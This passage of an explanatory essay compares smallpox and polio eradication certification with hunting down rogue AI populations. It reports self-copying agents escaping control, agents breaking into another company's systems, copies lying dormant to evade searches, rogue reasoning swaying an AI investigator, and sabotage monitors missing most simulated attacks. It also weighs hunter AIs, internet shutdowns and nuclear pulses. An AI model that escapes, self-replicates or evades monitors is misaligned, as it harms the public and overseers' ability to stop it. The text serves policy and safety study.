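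In *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026) calculated how much confidence those 23 months justified. For each of Nigeria's 774 local government areas, they multiplied the chances that an infected person would become paralysed, that someone would report the paralysis, that health workers would collect good stool samples and that the laboratory would find the virus. They made a similar calculation for sewage. If one area had one infection per 100,000 children, the whole system had a 5 to 9% chance of detecting it in a given month.

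Starting from even odds, one estimate put the probability that Nigeria was free of the virus by July 2016 at 85%, with an uncertainty range of 77 to 90%. The formula used above for smallpox gives almost the same answer. At 7% a month, the chance of 23 silent months if the virus were still there is 0.93^23, or about 19%. Starting from even odds, that leaves a 16% probability that the virus is still there.

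The virus was still there, but this does not refute the estimate, since an 85% probability should be wrong about one time in seven. The same method gave a 98% probability that the virus was gone in August 2020, when the authorities certified that transmission had stopped. Two episodes in one country are not much of a test, though. The result depends heavily on the level of infection the system is meant to detect. When that level was set at one infection per 10,000 children instead of one per 100,000, the model wrongly gave a high probability that the virus was gone by mid-2015.

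The virus survived in parts of Borno that conflict had made inaccessible to searchers. The paralysis figures gave little sign of this, because nearly all local areas were reporting well above the target rate. But because of the three-year rule, nobody had certified Nigeria as free of the virus when it reappeared.

In June 2022 the commission that certifies polio eradication moved away from a fixed three-year wait. According to *GCC reviews global certification criteria* (2022), from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, which runs the campaign, the commission now recommends a "flexible" approach that takes account of local circumstances. Sewage testing and genetic analysis may allow it to be confident sooner that the virus is gone. Judging each area separately would also allow a longer wait in places like Borno, where that would be sensible.

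Silent infection has not made certification impossible for polio. The commission declared wild poliovirus type 2 eradicated in 2015 and, according to Africanews' *Two down one to go WHO celebrates eradication of wild polio virus* (2019), type 3 in October 2019. Type 1 remains in Pakistan and Afghanistan, which had 41 cases in 2025, down from 99 in 2024, according to WHO's director-general, quoted in EMPHNET's *Vaccines are bringing us closer to the eradication of polio* (2026). WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (May 2026) still gives 2026 as the target for stopping transmission. But in November 2025 the certification commission had called that "highly unlikely" and said it could not certify eradication before 2029, according to GPEI's *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission for Certification* (2026).

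Karachi, Pakistan, shows why the polio campaign tests sewage. The city had reported no polio cases in 2025, but the virus kept appearing in its sewage. Most of the samples were genetically related, so the virus was still spreading within the city. If investigators had counted only visible illness, as they did for smallpox, Karachi would have seemed well on its way to certification.

Testing can also stop without anyone deciding to stop it. When the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan closed in October 2025, Afghan samples could no longer reach the laboratory in Islamabad that tested them. Until someone tests the backlog, the lack of positive results from those samples is no evidence that the virus has gone.

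The campaign can also use the virus's genes to measure what it has missed. Laboratories sometimes find an "orphan" virus, which differs so much from its closest known relative that it must have been spreading unnoticed for a long time. By early October 2025, nearly a quarter of that year's detections of circulating vaccine-derived polio, a form descended from the live oral vaccine, were orphans. Nigeria and Chad had the most.

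### What could be certified about AI

A commission on rogue AI would first have to decide what to certify. Usually it could hope to establish only that no active copy of a particular rogue population remains. The claim would also have to cover the whole world. WHO held that "eradication" could apply only to a continent or more, because travellers carried smallpox across borders so easily. Copies of an AI could cross borders within hours, so a cloud provider might declare its machines clean and receive new copies from another provider's machines the same day.

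The commission could not rely on a two-year wait. If a population copied itself every 54 minutes, as in Palisade's experiment, and had a 10% chance of being noticed each time, 40 generations would pass in 36 hours, so a weekend without sightings would be strong evidence that it was gone. But a fixed period without sightings would be weak evidence if the copies lay dormant during searches.

#### Logs from computing providers

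Providers' logs could show which accounts had rented powerful processors, for how long, who had paid, and how much data had moved in and out. The commission could use them to confirm that the known rogue accounts had closed and to look for others with similar payments or connections. As with the routine reporting described in a smallpox country report, the commission would need to ask how many providers had sent logs and whether any logs were missing.

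The logs would not show what a program was doing, so a rogue agent could still pass for an ordinary customer. They also would not cover hijacked office machines, privately owned servers or providers that refused to cooperate. Suppose a surviving population had a one-in-five chance of being entirely outside the logs, and the logs always detected it otherwise. A clean result would then reduce the probability of survival only from 50% to 17%. A rogue agent that had broken into the machine keeping the logs might also have altered them, so investigators would want duplicates stored elsewhere.

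#### Inventories of hardware and weights

An inventory of processors would show where the most capable models could run. Inspectors could compare manufacturers' sales records with the machines they found in data centres and look for the missing ones. The inventory would not show what the machines were running, and it would not help much with smaller models, which can run on far more machines.

An inventory of weights could work only for a model that its developer had never published. The developer could list everyone who had ever held the file, and inspectors could check each copy against a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents. Inspectors could also watch unneeded copies being deleted, as a WHO adviser watched South Africa destroy its smallpox stocks in 1983. But changing even one number in the file would change the fingerprint, so a search for it would miss a slightly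 modified copy. The inventory would also list only the copies people had declared, the same problem WHO had with forgotten vials.

#### Independent inspectors

Inspectors could check whether the logs were complete, whether the declared hardware was where its owners said it was, and whether a company's monitoring staff would notice a harmless test agent planted on their systems. Like the smallpox commissions, they would judge the quality of other people's searches, because they could examine only a small fraction of the world's computers themselves.

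The South American commission shows why it matters who does this work. The developer whose model escaped would want the matter closed, and so would a provider whose customers were waiting to reconnect. As in Indonesia, a commission for rogue AI could include people from the organisations most likely to suffer if a copy survived, such as banks or hospitals. Rival developers would have the expertise, but they might gain from keeping a competitor shut down. Inspectors would also need to choose the sites and dates themselves, a freedom that OpenAI did not give the researchers who investigated the July incident.

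Some places would be closed to foreigners. WHO faced this problem in India and appointed a senior Indian military doctor to the commission so that it could visit restricted areas. Military data centres might need a similar arrangement. Outsiders would have to trust that member's word, but otherwise those areas would go uninspected.

#### Putting a number on the silence

Inspectors could estimate the detection rate, which the two-year rule left unstated, by planting test agents. If monitoring staff caught 30% of the planted agents each month, the probability of 12 months without a detection while a rogue population was still running would be 0.7^12, or about 1.4%. That would be as persuasive as the smallpox calculation, but only if the planted agents hid as well as the real ones. The real ones might hide better, and some would be on systems where inspectors had not run the tests.

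New populations would be another difficulty. Nightingale and colleagues allowed for a chance of about one in 1,000 each month that someone would bring polio back into Nigeria. If *r* is the monthly chance of a new start and *s* is the monthly chance of detection, the probability that something is running undetected cannot settle below

r(1 − s) / [s(1 − r)].

For polio in Nigeria, with *s* at 9%, the floor is about 1%. For a rogue system built on a published model, suppose *r* is 5% and *s* is 30%. The floor is about 12% however long the silence lasts, so governments would have to keep searching.

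Files also lack the genetic clock that exposes orphan polioviruses, since a copy made yesterday is identical to one made a year ago. But a copy found after a long period with no detections would probably have notes, and its host would have billing or access records. Investigators could use these to work out how long the copy had been running and which searches had missed it, then correct their estimate of the detection rate.

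#### After the certificate

WHO kept investigating rumours of smallpox after 1980. *Post-Eradication Operations* records 131 that reached WHO headquarters between 1980 and 1986, all of them false. Chickenpox accounted for 54, measles for 19, skin diseases for 16 and mistaken news reports for the other 42. India dealt with about 2,000 more rumours between 1980 and 1984 without referring most of them to WHO. The official history argues that without this work some rumours would have damaged public confidence or even restarted mass vaccination.

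Rumours of rogue AI would probably be more common than rumours of smallpox, because a misconfigured program or an ordinary criminal could look similar from outside. WHO advised governments not to resume vaccination until an experienced doctor had examined the patient and a laboratory had seen the virus particles under an electron microscope. A similar rule for AI, requiring investigators to compare a suspected rogue AI with records of the original system, could prevent one strange server from triggering a nationwide shutdown.

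## Who does the pursuing: people, tools or autonomous systems

People did every part of the smallpox campaign, from knocking on doors to certifying eradication. Anyone hunting a rogue AI population would have software and would need to decide how much of the work to give it. One option is to use bounded tools, which each do one defined task and stop, and leave the decisions to people. The other is to use pursuer systems, which would find and disable rogue copies, deciding their own steps with little or no human approval.

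### How the smallpox campaign divided the work

For most of the programme, the Smallpox Eradication unit in Geneva had ten staff: four medical officers, an administrative officer, a technical officer and four secretaries. Senior WHO officials had thought even this too many. Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist, led the unit from 1966 to 1977, and Isao Arita of Japan succeeded him. *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967–1980* records that most of the professional staff came to spend 50 to 70% of their time travelling.

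The Geneva staff kept field workers supplied and informed. They tried to answer every query from the field within 48 hours, shipped vaccine and needles, published a surveillance report every two or three weeks, and circulated field workers' observations twice a month. They called the programme's handbook a draft because they expected national staff to change its methods as they learned.

A shortage of staff slowed the campaign. In late 1970 WHO approved three more medical officers as a travelling emergency team, but Ethiopia and West Pakistan needed them so badly that they stayed there. According to the official history, with more staff the unit could have run more field studies and demonstrations and visited more donors, which would almost certainly have brought eradication sooner.

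National programmes employed the searchers, more than 120,000 of them in a single Indian search. Supervisors at each level attended a session of a day or two and then taught the level below. The programme designed its forms so that filling one in correctly guided the worker through the job. By one estimate, a national search in India needed eight tonnes of paper.

Epidemiologists did the work that called for more judgement. According to *India and the Himalayan Area*, another chapter of the official history, they confirmed diagnoses, organised containment and looked for the source of each infection. WHO's policy was that countries should buy their own locally made equipment, but it bought the epidemiologists Indian-made jeeps because the usual procedures would have taken too long.

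The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign during the Cold War. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed it to the World Health Assembly in Minneapolis in 1958. The Soviet Union gave well over a billion doses of vaccine, the United States sent epidemiologists and paid for much of the West African programme, and Soviet doctors worked under Henderson in Geneva. Henderson's unit alternated its weekly specimen shipments between Atlanta and Moscow to avoid overloading either laboratory. This also gave each superpower first-hand evidence of where smallpox remained.

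The Center for Global Development estimates that the campaign from 1967 to 1979 cost about 300 million dollars. Countries with smallpox paid roughly 200 million of that, and international donors paid 98 million.

*The Intensified Programme, 1967–1980*, the official history's chapter on the programme, opens with the features of smallpox that made it easy to control. It closes by attributing the success to the existence of an international organisation, capable staff who learned from experience, a plan made of principles instead of orders, and continuing research. People hunting rogue AI could copy these strengths of the programme, but not the features of smallpox that made eradication possible.

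The campaign also forced some people to cooperate. An article in Nepali Times cites the historian Paul Greenough, who found that staff in India and Bangladesh sometimes relied on "heavy-handed methods". In Bihar in 1975, health officials took police with them to a tribal person's house. Some American epidemiologists working for WHO also intimidated local health officials between 1973 and 1975. Coercion helped to contain outbreaks, but villagers and health workers resented it, and it may have made people warier of later vaccination campaigns.

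Coerced vaccination was not common in South Asia or elsewhere, according to the same article. It also reports the view that WHO's programme caused some refusals by doing too little to explain vaccination and by sending vaccinators when working people were unlikely to be free. Pursuers of rogue AI would also be tempted to use force, since many of the machines they wanted to clean would belong to people who had not asked for help.

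### A vaccine that was alive

Smallpox vaccinators used one replicating agent against another. The vaccine contained live vaccinia virus, which multiplied in the skin and raised a blister that dried to a scab. The immune system usually cleared the virus within about three weeks.

In people whose immune systems could not control the vaccine virus, it could keep destroying tissue around the vaccination site and spread through the body, often fatally. Eczema could also let it spread across the skin. A 1968 US survey found nine deaths from about 14 million vaccinations. In 1984 the US Army vaccinated a recruit without knowing that he had HIV, and he developed sores over much of his body.

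Vaccinia rarely passed from a vaccinated person to a close contact. Its reproduction number among people was far below 1, and each vaccination required a person with a needle. Even so, the virus may have escaped into animals. In 1999 scientists in Brazil found a vaccinia virus infecting dairy cows and the people who milked them. Some of the scientists suggested that it descended from a vaccine used in Brazil's smallpox campaign, though its origin is still disputed.

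Vaccinators could rely on the immune system to keep vaccinia in check. A computer has nothing comparable that would reliably remove a pursuer system once it had done its job, so the designers would have to build in limits. They could copy two features of vaccination. A pursuer should not be able to start another copy of itself without a person's approval, and it should stop after a fixed time unless someone renews it.

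### Programs that hunted other programs

The first program to hunt another appeared in the early 1970s. Bob Thomas, at the American research company BBN, wrote Creeper, which moved between computers on the ARPANET, the network that preceded the internet, and displayed a message inviting people to catch it. His colleague Ray Tomlinson wrote a version that left copies behind, and then wrote Reaper, which moved through the network deleting them. Reaper apparently worked, but Creeper did not hide or resist deletion, it ran on only one type of computer system, and the network was so small that its operators could have telephoned one another.

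In August 2003, a worm called Blaster spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. A week later, somebody released a second worm, Welchia, which got into computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. Its unknown writer had programmed it to delete itself in 2004. Welchia could clean and protect computers without any staff or anyone's consent.

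Welchia also clogged networks by sending out so many signals in search of new machines. It interfered with Air Canada's check-in systems and took up most of the capacity of the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network. In September it stopped the US State Department from checking visa applicants for several hours. Welchia did what its writer had apparently intended, so making a pursuer obey its instructions would not have prevented the harm. Nobody had tested it on large networks first, and nobody could call it back.

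Police used people and a tool of limited scope against Emotet, a program that began in 2014 as a way to steal bank details. Its operators later sold other criminals access to the computers it had infected. The US Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021. Investigators from eight countries, coordinated by the European agencies Europol and Eurojust, mapped the several hundred servers that controlled the network. In January 2021 they took over those servers, so infected computers contacted the police instead of the criminals.

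German police then supplied a small update, which the servers sent to the infected machines. Its only function was to remove Emotet on 25 April. The delay gave owners about three months to look for anything else the criminals had installed. The police did not have to search for victims or spread a program from one machine to the next, because Emotet's own control system delivered the update.

The Emotet investigation had taken more than two years, and the malware returned in November 2021, when computers infected with another criminal program began installing a new version. The method also depended on central servers that investigators could seize. Conficker's infected computers could pass updates directly to each other, and a rogue AI population might have no centre. Emotet is good evidence that people can dismantle a large network with a simple tool, but weak evidence that they could do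 it quickly.

### The case for pursuer systems

Rogue AI's speed, ability to hide and ability to adapt make it harder to leave every decision to people. A copy in Palisade's experiment took about 54 minutes to make another, and Gruetzemacher warns that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. Villagers could recognise smallpox from a picture, but finding a hidden copy of an AI may mean reading millions of records, and METR's investigators already needed AI to read one week of them after the July incident. A population of copies that changed its methods every few days would also outpace people who took weeks to write, test and approve each new tool.

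*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, considers a "hunter/killer AI" that would spread through the systems a rogue AI had infected and remove it. The hunter would need to be skilled enough at hacking to establish itself in those systems, overcome an opponent that adapts and has large computing resources of its own, and stay under human control. Vermeer thinks the last two requirements may be incompatible, because the restrictions that kept the hunter under control might also make it too weak to win.

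The hunter's one advantage would be computing power. Governments could give it whole data centres, while a rogue AI might have to gather computing power from scattered machines it had broken into. Vermeer suggests that this could make up for the restrictions on the hunter, provided more computing power makes a system more capable. Gruetzemacher is less optimistic, and expects an effective hunter to need about as much freedom as the rogue AI. He would use the hunter after containment, to remove the surviving copies, because it could not quickly cut off the data centres and networks that a rogue AI depends on.

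Vermeer also describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves, adapt to new environments and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. He would ideally give them a kill switch, but treats it as optional because the rogue AI might find and use it. Vermin without a switch would be a second uncontrolled population, released on purpose, and would take computing power from everyone else too.

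Vermeer classes both as tools because he means narrow models with little or no autonomy. But a program that spreads, adapts and chooses what to attack is much closer to a pursuer system than to the update that removed Emotet.

### The case for people with bounded tools

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that very capable AI need not be an agent with goals of its own. He describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each performing tasks for people. A translation system could draw on vast knowledge of history and chemistry and still only translate text. A person could combine many such services to do almost anything a general agent could.

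He distinguishes tactical decisions, where speed often matters most, from strategic ones, where quality matters more. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so people can choose the strategy themselves and still respond quickly. He also argues that people could use highly capable services to build strong defences unopposed, before dangerous agents appeared.

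In a hunt for rogue AI, one service might list every machine that a stolen password opens and another might disconnect a machine when told to, but neither would choose the target. India's smallpox programme divided its work similarly when it stopped asking the people who found cases to contain them as well. Separate tools would also limit the damage from errors, because a faulty detector could flag the wrong machine but could not wipe it.

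Drexler concedes that the same services would make dangerous agents easier to build. Critics add that protecting every computer against every misuse would eventually require systems that decide for themselves, the kind of agents he hoped to avoid. This seems right for a defence that must operate everywhere at all times. It is less persuasive for a campaign against one known population, where people can choose the target and the rules once and apply them to thousands of machines.

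Central points of control strengthen the case for tools. A cloud company can close an account, and a model provider can cancel a key, without sending a program into anyone else's computer. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that versions of the technology exist but that, according to the group, developers would have to strengthen them against determined attempts to defeat them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to agree to require the mechanism in every advanced chip. These measures would do little about a small open model running on hijacked office computers.

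Human approval may be only a small part of the delay, which weakens the argument that pursuit needs autonomous systems for speed. At the success rate of the best open model in Palisade's test, pursuers would have about 2 hours 41 minutes to remove the average copy. If a person took ten minutes to check each suspect machine before a tool disconnected it, the check would use about 6% of that time. If tools flagged 1,000 machines an hour, about 167 people would need to be working at any moment, which would take a staff of some 800 to cover nights and weekends. That is less than 1% of the workforce for one smallpox search in India.

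Most of the delay comes before the check, since companies typically take days to notice an intrusion. There can also be a delay afterward if the tool has to wait for an owner's permission or a court order, as Conficker's defenders sometimes did. Governments could grant much of that authority in advance. But if the tools flagged a million machines an hour, the same check would require 167,000 people working at once, more than the smallpox campaign ever had. Pursuer systems are therefore most needed after early containment has failed.

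A pursuer system might also escape control. It would need the skills that make a rogue AI dangerous, including breaking into computers and keeping access to them, and permission to use those skills widely. If it escaped, people would have two populations of rogue AI to hunt. It could also be misled, because it would have to read files that its opponent had written. The AI that helped METR investigate the July incident only had to read records, yet the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it.

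People with bounded tools can also do harm. At WHO headquarters, a secretary used to unpack specimens from suspected smallpox patients at an ordinary desk in an open room. Nobody caught the disease there, but the official history calls the practice unthinkable by later standards.

### Two more drastic options

Vermeer's paper covers measures the United States could in theory take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, against a rogue AI that threatened humanity or the government's survival. He examines using AI tools, shutting down the internet and setting off nuclear weapons to damage electronics. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, though he thinks they would probably be better when people know where the system is.

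An internet shutdown would aim to stop copies from spreading and working together. Vermeer looks at three ways to do it.

- Disrupting the system that routes traffic between networks would mean controlling nearly all of the largest network operators, many of them outside the United States.
- Disabling the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses may be more practicable. Nine of the twelve organisations that run its top level have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in allied countries.
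- Disconnecting the physical links would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and he judges it infeasible without rebuilding much of the network first.

He thinks the first two might work, at least for a while, but doubts they would stop a very capable system. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the rogue AI, and people would still have to coordinate its removal without the internet. The shutdown would also disrupt banking, public safety and the control of essential services.

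Nuclear warheads exploded in space would create a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, inducing damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong enough field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land about 150.

Buildings would weaken the pulse, perhaps especially those that house large computing facilities, and nobody could know how well it would work without trying it. The pulse might do more damage to the power grid, which people would need to fight back. Other nuclear states could also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the method may not be viable.

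He rates AI tools as more likely to work than the other two, though "highly speculative". Existing technical measures are unlikely to be reliable against a rogue AI that has already spread worldwide, so he puts the most weight on preventing that situation. He also urges governments to plan together before a crisis so that they can respond quickly at the local, regional and national levels, which is closer to how the smallpox campaign worked than one country acting for the whole world.

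### Deciding when to act

The smallpox programme sent a team to a village after a single confirmed case. The response was inexpensive and did little harm if the diagnosis was wrong, so the programme could set a low threshold for acting. Disconnecting one server is similarly inexpensive and low-risk, but shutting down a country's networks is neither, and governments have not settled what evidence would justify it.

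*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) found "no clear thresholds" for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Developers' safety frameworks differ on how to escalate a risk, and experts disagree about which warning signs matter most. The paper recommends that developers write clear escalation procedures and practise them, and that governments consider making incident reporting compulsory.

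RAND has also run an exercise, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025), in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In each of the four runs, they had to work out what the attack meant for national security, discuss the options and recommend a response to the president.

Gruetzemacher grades the possible measures by how much disruption they would cause. He treats an AI that resists control differently from an accident, such as automated systems reacting to each other too fast for people to follow. Breaking the connection usually ends an accident, so he recommends circuit breakers that act automatically and reset quickly. Stock exchanges halt trading in this way when prices fall sharply, and nuclear reactors have similar emergency shutdowns. An AI that resists control calls for deliberate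 steps, each kept in force until investigators confirm that the threat is gone.

| Class | Against an AI that resists control | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: little or no disruption to essential infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using AI countermeasures | Automatic off switches, closed test environments, points where a person must approve |
| 1: significant restrictions | Dividing or shutting down networks, cutting off computing power, working with other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, controls on computing power |
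| 2: widespread shutdown | Turning off power and industrial production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting links across borders |

Each step up would require approval from a higher level of government. Class 2 measures could affect billions of people's medical care, food and water, so Gruetzemacher would require very strong evidence and the highest political authority. He allows one possible exception, which is that if the people in charge of the infrastructure could not reach each other, they might need standing instructions to shut it down anyway.

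Gruetzemacher admits that the lines between these classes are grey, and he does not supply the missing thresholds, such as a number of copies or an amount of damage at which to move from one class to the next. It is also unclear which class a hunter/killer AI belongs to, since his table lists AI countermeasures under Class 0 while a footnote puts Vermeer's tools under Class 1. This matters because a Class 0 measure could go ahead without the political approval that a Class 1 measure would need.

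His argument about resilience also bears on the threshold. If hospitals and food suppliers could cope with a shutdown, leaders would be more willing to order one early. False alarms would become less harmful, as they had for smallpox.

### The switches that companies are building

In September 2026 several companies described kill switches for their own agents. OpenAI changed its procedures after the July incident, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Axios, an AI monitor now reads the reasoning OpenAI's agents write out as they work and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

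Under the rule, the agent stops if staff are unsure, so their uncertainty no longer gives it more time. Thirty minutes is also less time than a copy took to make another in Palisade's test. But the company made its claim about July after it had studied the attack, so the claim is weaker evidence than catching a new attack would be. OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". In Drexler's terms, automating the shutdown would still leave strategy to people if they had decided in advance what counts as severe.

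A fast switch is of little use if the monitor misses most of what should trigger it, and Anthropic has concentrated on whether AI monitors can spot sabotage. In a test connected with Claude Opus 4.6, the monitoring ran ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. It caught eight attacks every time, twelve between one and nine times, and the other 20 never. A single run would therefore have caught between 23% and 47% of the attacks on average. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

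MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. An operator can use it to stop a single request, session or agent, or a whole company's account, and it blocks the credentials the agent needs for its work. MuleSoft says the stop works even if the agent tries to get around it, but Axios does not report an independent test.

All three arrangements cover agents that a company runs or supervises. They could keep a rogue population from forming, much as vaccinating laboratory staff could prevent an outbreak. They would not reach copies run from stolen weights on someone else's computers, unless those copies still depended on credentials that a company could cancel.

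### What is left for people

Supporters of either approach would leave the largest decisions to people, but they would divide the daily work differently. The table shows each approach in its simplest form.

| Task | People with bounded tools | Pursuer systems |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which AI system to hunt | People | People |
| Searching | People choose where to look, and tools read the records | The pursuer chooses where to look |
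| Confirming a case | People check each machine or approve a rule for a group of them | The pursuer decides |
| Disconnecting and cleaning | Tools act once people approve | The pursuer acts, and people review a sample afterwards |
| Responding to new behaviour | People write, test and release a new tool | The pursuer changes its own method |
| Shutting down networks or power | Governments | Governments |
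| Checking the work | Outside assessors look for missed copies | Assessors also test whether the pursuer obeys and can be stopped |
| Ending the campaign | Experts judge whether any rogue copies remain | Experts must also judge whether any pursuers remain |

The last row would matter most for pursuers that copy themselves. Their operators might try to keep a complete list, but a pursuer that had gone wrong would be the most likely to be missing. Certification would then have to cover the pursuers too, and hidden and dormant copies would cause the same difficulties.

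Governments could also combine autonomous systems with bounded tools. A developer could use an autonomous system in its own data centres, where it can test the system beforehand and cut the power. On other people's computers, pursuers would need the owner's consent or a legal order, and a bounded tool would be easier to explain to an owner or a judge. An owner might agree to a program that removes one named file on a given date, as the Emotet update did, but reasonably refuse one that chooses what to remove.
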